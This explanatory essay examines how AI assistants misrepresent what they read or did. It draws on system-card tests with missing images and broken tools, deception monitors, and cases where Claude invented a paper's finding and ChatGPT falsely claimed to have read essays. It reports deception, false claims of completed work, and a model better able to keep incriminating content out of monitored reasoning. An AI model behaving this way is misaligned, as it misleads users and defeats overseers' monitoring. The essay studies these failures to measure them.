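The best-known tests of this failure are in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In one, OpenAI deleted all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, and counted an answer as a failure if the model responded as though it could see the chart. OpenAI classified 87 percent of responses from o3, its earlier reasoning model, as deceptive, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5's reasoning version. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI's announcement published the same day, gives the o3 result as 86.7 percent, the figure that is widely repeated. Because the test was designed to provoke the failure, this result doesn't mean that o3 invented 87 percent of its answers about images in ordinary use.

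In a second test, the model needed to browse the web but its browsing tool didn't work. o3 gave deceptive responses 61 percent of the time and GPT-5 11 percent. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar tasks, in which tools were broken or something was missing from the request, and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't complete them. The results therefore show that the training worked on the kinds of failure it targeted, but they are weaker evidence about other kinds.

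The improvement on missing images didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for GPT-5.2, splits the test by how strictly the prompt restricts the form of the answer:

| Model | Missing image, lenient format | Missing image, strict format | Broken browsing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 34.3% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 88.8% | 9.1% |

OpenAI's explanation is that some prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", and GPT-5.2 followed them instead of declining to answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also did much worse than GPT-5.1 when the format was lenient. But such instructions do create a conflict, because a model told to reply with only a number can't report that the chart is missing without breaking the instruction, and "14" will look to the user like a count from the chart.

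The missing-image rate is a poor summary of a model's honesty. In the December card, that rate rose while the share of responses in real traffic that OpenAI classified as deceptive fell from 7.7 percent for GPT-5.1 to 1.6 percent for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI gets the traffic figures from a monitor, a model that reads the assistant's written reasoning as well as its answer. For GPT-5, the monitor flagged about 2.1 percent of responses, or 210 in every 10,000. On OpenAI's own test conversations, 81 percent of its flags were correct and it caught 84 percent of the deceptive cases. If it were equally accurate on real traffic, about 170 of the 210 flags would be correct and it would miss about 32 more deceptive responses, for a total of roughly 200. But if deception is rarer in real traffic than in the test conversations, a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

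The monitor's categories include false reports about which tools the model ran or what they returned, along with many other behaviors. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in only one category, where it decided not to cite sources although its instructions required citations. OpenAI notes that many of these cases had no relevant source to cite. In those cases, leaving out the citation seems more honest than attaching an irrelevant one.

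### Tests from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a similar test. The model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this, even if it answers correctly from memory. The test therefore measures whether the model gives a false impression separately from whether its answer is wrong. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra.

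Another test covers explicit false reports about coding work, including claims to have completed or verified something. Sol made misleading reports four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to elicit dishonesty, and ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to prevent dishonesty. ChatGPT users should therefore see lower rates, while companies that build on the model with their own instructions may see rates closer to those in the tests.

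Anthropic tests for what it calls input hallucinations. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes these as cases in which Claude claims to have tools it wasn't given or invents the content of missing inputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed tasks. Large improvements in this area seem common. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a reading of an earlier card by the consultancy Digital Applied, gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6 percent for Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6.

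### A summary of a paper about poetry

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack. Claude said the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester and one in Bristol, and analysed the poems to learn what people thought about environmental change. They didn't study memory, and the figure appears nowhere in the paper. Claude also dated the paper to 2019 instead of 2018.

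The finding and the date were both false, regardless of what Claude had read. By giving a figure as exact as 27 percent, Claude also implied that somebody had measured something. Illingworth remarks that such a detail "makes a sentence feel checked". Anyone who summarises a paper on request also implies that they have looked at it.

Whether that last implication was false depends on whether Illingworth supplied the paper or only identified it, which he doesn't mention. If Claude had only the title, it hadn't read the paper as the summary implied. If it had the full text, it may have processed every page and still misreported the contents. The user receives the same false summary either way, but the developer would have to make the system report that it has no document in the first case and stick to the document it has in the second.

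Claude didn't explicitly claim to have read the paper, as far as Illingworth reports. ChatGPT did make such a claim to the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who published their exchange in 2025. She had given it links to her essays and asked for help choosing among them. Its praise for essays it hadn't opened only implied that it had read them, but when she asked whether it was really reading them, it falsely said that it was.

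Illingworth caught the invented finding because he knew the paper. He now asks for the original source of every claim he intends to repeat, and the exact sentence that supports it. He warns that a model can invent the quotation too, so the request is useful only if the user opens the source.

### Lying and misleading

Philosophers usually say that a person lies if she says something she believes to be false, normally in order to deceive. She merely misleads if she causes a false belief without saying anything she believes to be false. A student who has read only a plot summary lies if she tells her teacher, "I finished the novel." If she says, "The ending surprised me," and the ending in the summary did surprise her, she tells the truth but misleads him into thinking she read the novel.

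The philosopher Jennifer Saul doubts that lying is generally morally worse than misleading someone with a true statement. Many people think it is, because a misled listener draws the false conclusion himself and could have asked a further question. In one of Saul's examples, a man who wants to kill a woman with a peanut allergy cooks her a meal with peanut oil. He could lie and tell her that the meal is safe, or he could truthfully say that he didn't put any peanuts in it. It is hard to believe that choosing the true statement makes him any better.

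The excuse is especially weak for an assistant. The teacher can ask the student about chapter twelve and probably find out what she read. A user can also ask a follow-up question, but Guinzburg's exchange shows that the reply may also be false, and users rarely have access to the log that would show whether it is true. The distinction is still useful for designing tests, because an automatic search for phrases such as "I read" will find the first reply about the press release but miss the third.

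Lying and misleading both depend on what the speaker believes and intends, and it is uncertain whether a model has beliefs or intentions. Without them, "I read the press release" would be false but not a lie. One substitute is to compare a model's written reasoning with its answer. If the model writes in its reasoning that an image is missing and then describes the image in its answer, the mismatch looks much like lying. Another is to check for consistency, as the MASK benchmark does. It tests whether pressure makes a model assert something it believes to be false, where "believes" refers roughly to what it answers without the pressure. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports a MASK honesty rate of 95.4 percent for Mythos Preview and 90.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. MASK measures something close to lying, but a model could score perfectly on it and still mislead people by implication.

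The other response is to leave intention out. OpenAI defines deception as a response that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took", and whether a response misrepresents an action depends only on what it says and what the model is recorded as doing. The Munich court likewise interpreted Google's overviews by how a sensible public would understand them. This is probably enough for a user deciding whether to rely on an answer. But "deception" is a loaded word here, because it would cover a model that never registered the missing file as well as one that registered it and covered it up.

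### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the model should behave and why. The version published in January 2026 prohibits lying, including white lies. It also says Claude should never try to create false impressions, including through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implicature. Claude must also express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and be honest about what it did and didn't do. These rules apply to sincere assertions, so writing a persuasive essay at a user's request doesn't violate them.

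Because the rule on deception uses the word "try", it is unclear whether Claude breaks it by answering from memory without registering that a file is missing. In that case, Claude may not have tried to create any impression. The standards on confidence and on reporting its own actions are easier to apply because compliance can be checked without determining what Claude intended.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, also covers more than false statements. By default, the assistant should not mislead users by deliberately leaving out information that would materially change their understanding. It should be open about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, especially where a reasonable user would be surprised. On uncertainty, the Model Spec ranks a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and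 a confident wrong answer. Because this ranking concerns whether the answer is right, a confident right answer about a press release the assistant couldn't open would rank first. The assistant would still have to tell the user that it couldn't open the file, though, under the rule about being open with users.

Both developers therefore have rules against the third reply as well as the first, but their models may not always follow them. OpenAI described GPT-5.2's behaviour with missing images as one of many possible trade-offs between following instructions and other aims. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often complies with a developer's instructions to assert something it knows to be false if it judges the harm to be low. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's constitution, which forbids white lies.

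### Scoring what an answer implies

An answer's implications are harder to score than its statements, because they depend on what readers infer. The experiment on the four museum wordings would ask people how they think the assistant produced its answer. A developer can score any answer by asking the same question. The answer is misleading to the extent that readers draw conclusions the system's log contradicts. The log has to include searches, any errors, and the exact text that reached the model.

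Readers may also assume things about assistants whatever the answer says, so the test needs a control group. These readers see the same answer with an added sentence that discloses what happened. For each false conclusion, the score is:

misleading effect = share who draw it from the original answer − share who draw it from the disclosed version

Suppose an assistant writes "The Centre Pompidou is closed until 2030" and links to the museum's site. The log shows that the site returned an error and that the date came from a single travel blog. With invented figures, the results might be:

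| What readers conclude | True, by the log? | Original answer | Disclosed version | Misleading effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system opened the museum's page | No | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| It compared two or more sources | No | 35% | 20% | 15 points |
| It ran a search | Yes | 90% | 85% | None |

The answer's main fault is that it implies the system opened the museum's page. Averaging the two effects into one score would be a mistake, since a user may care a great deal about one and little about the other. The last row is there to catch disclosures with so many apologies that readers think the system didn't search at all.

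Paying a hundred readers for every answer would be expensive, so a developer would probably train a language model to predict their conclusions and regularly compare its predictions with those of real readers. When OpenAI compared a model that grades factual claims with human graders, they agreed 75 percent of the time, and OpenAI's own inspection suggested that the model tended to catch more real errors than the human graders did. With implicature, however, any mismatch with readers is the model's error, because the readers' conclusions are what is being measured.

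### Partial reading and hidden reasoning

Most of these tests remove an entire input or disable a tool. Ordinary searches more often leave the assistant with part of what it needs, such as a two-line snippet, the first ten pages of a long report or an old copy of a website. Saying "The report doesn't mention costs" after reading only those ten pages would be misleading if the costs were on page forty. A developer could test this by truncating documents at known points and asking about what comes after the cut. Claims to have checked something need a similar test outside coding, such as comparing "I confirmed this with several sources" with the number of pages the assistant opened.

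Tests that check for an acknowledgement also don't measure what users understood. An assistant might write five confident paragraphs and mention only in the last line that search was unavailable. That answer would pass the test in the Astra card, but many readers may never reach the last line.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes measuring deception in real use by taking real conversations with an older model, having the new one rewrite the last reply, and labelling the results automatically. This covers requests that no test designer would think of, but where the labels depend on the model's written reasoning, they can miss deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal. OpenAI found that Astra controls its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring,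 so it doesn't show that Astra hides anything in normal use. Still, a fall in flagged responses could mean that a model deceives users less often or that the monitor catches less of the deception. A log of searches and opened pages doesn't have this weakness, because the system that runs the tools can record it without relying on anything the model writes.

The simplest test is to ask an assistant to summarise "the attached report" without attaching one. Outsiders can run it without seeing any logs, because any summary must be invented. To check an answer based on a real search, they would need the provider to show which pages the model received and how much of each.
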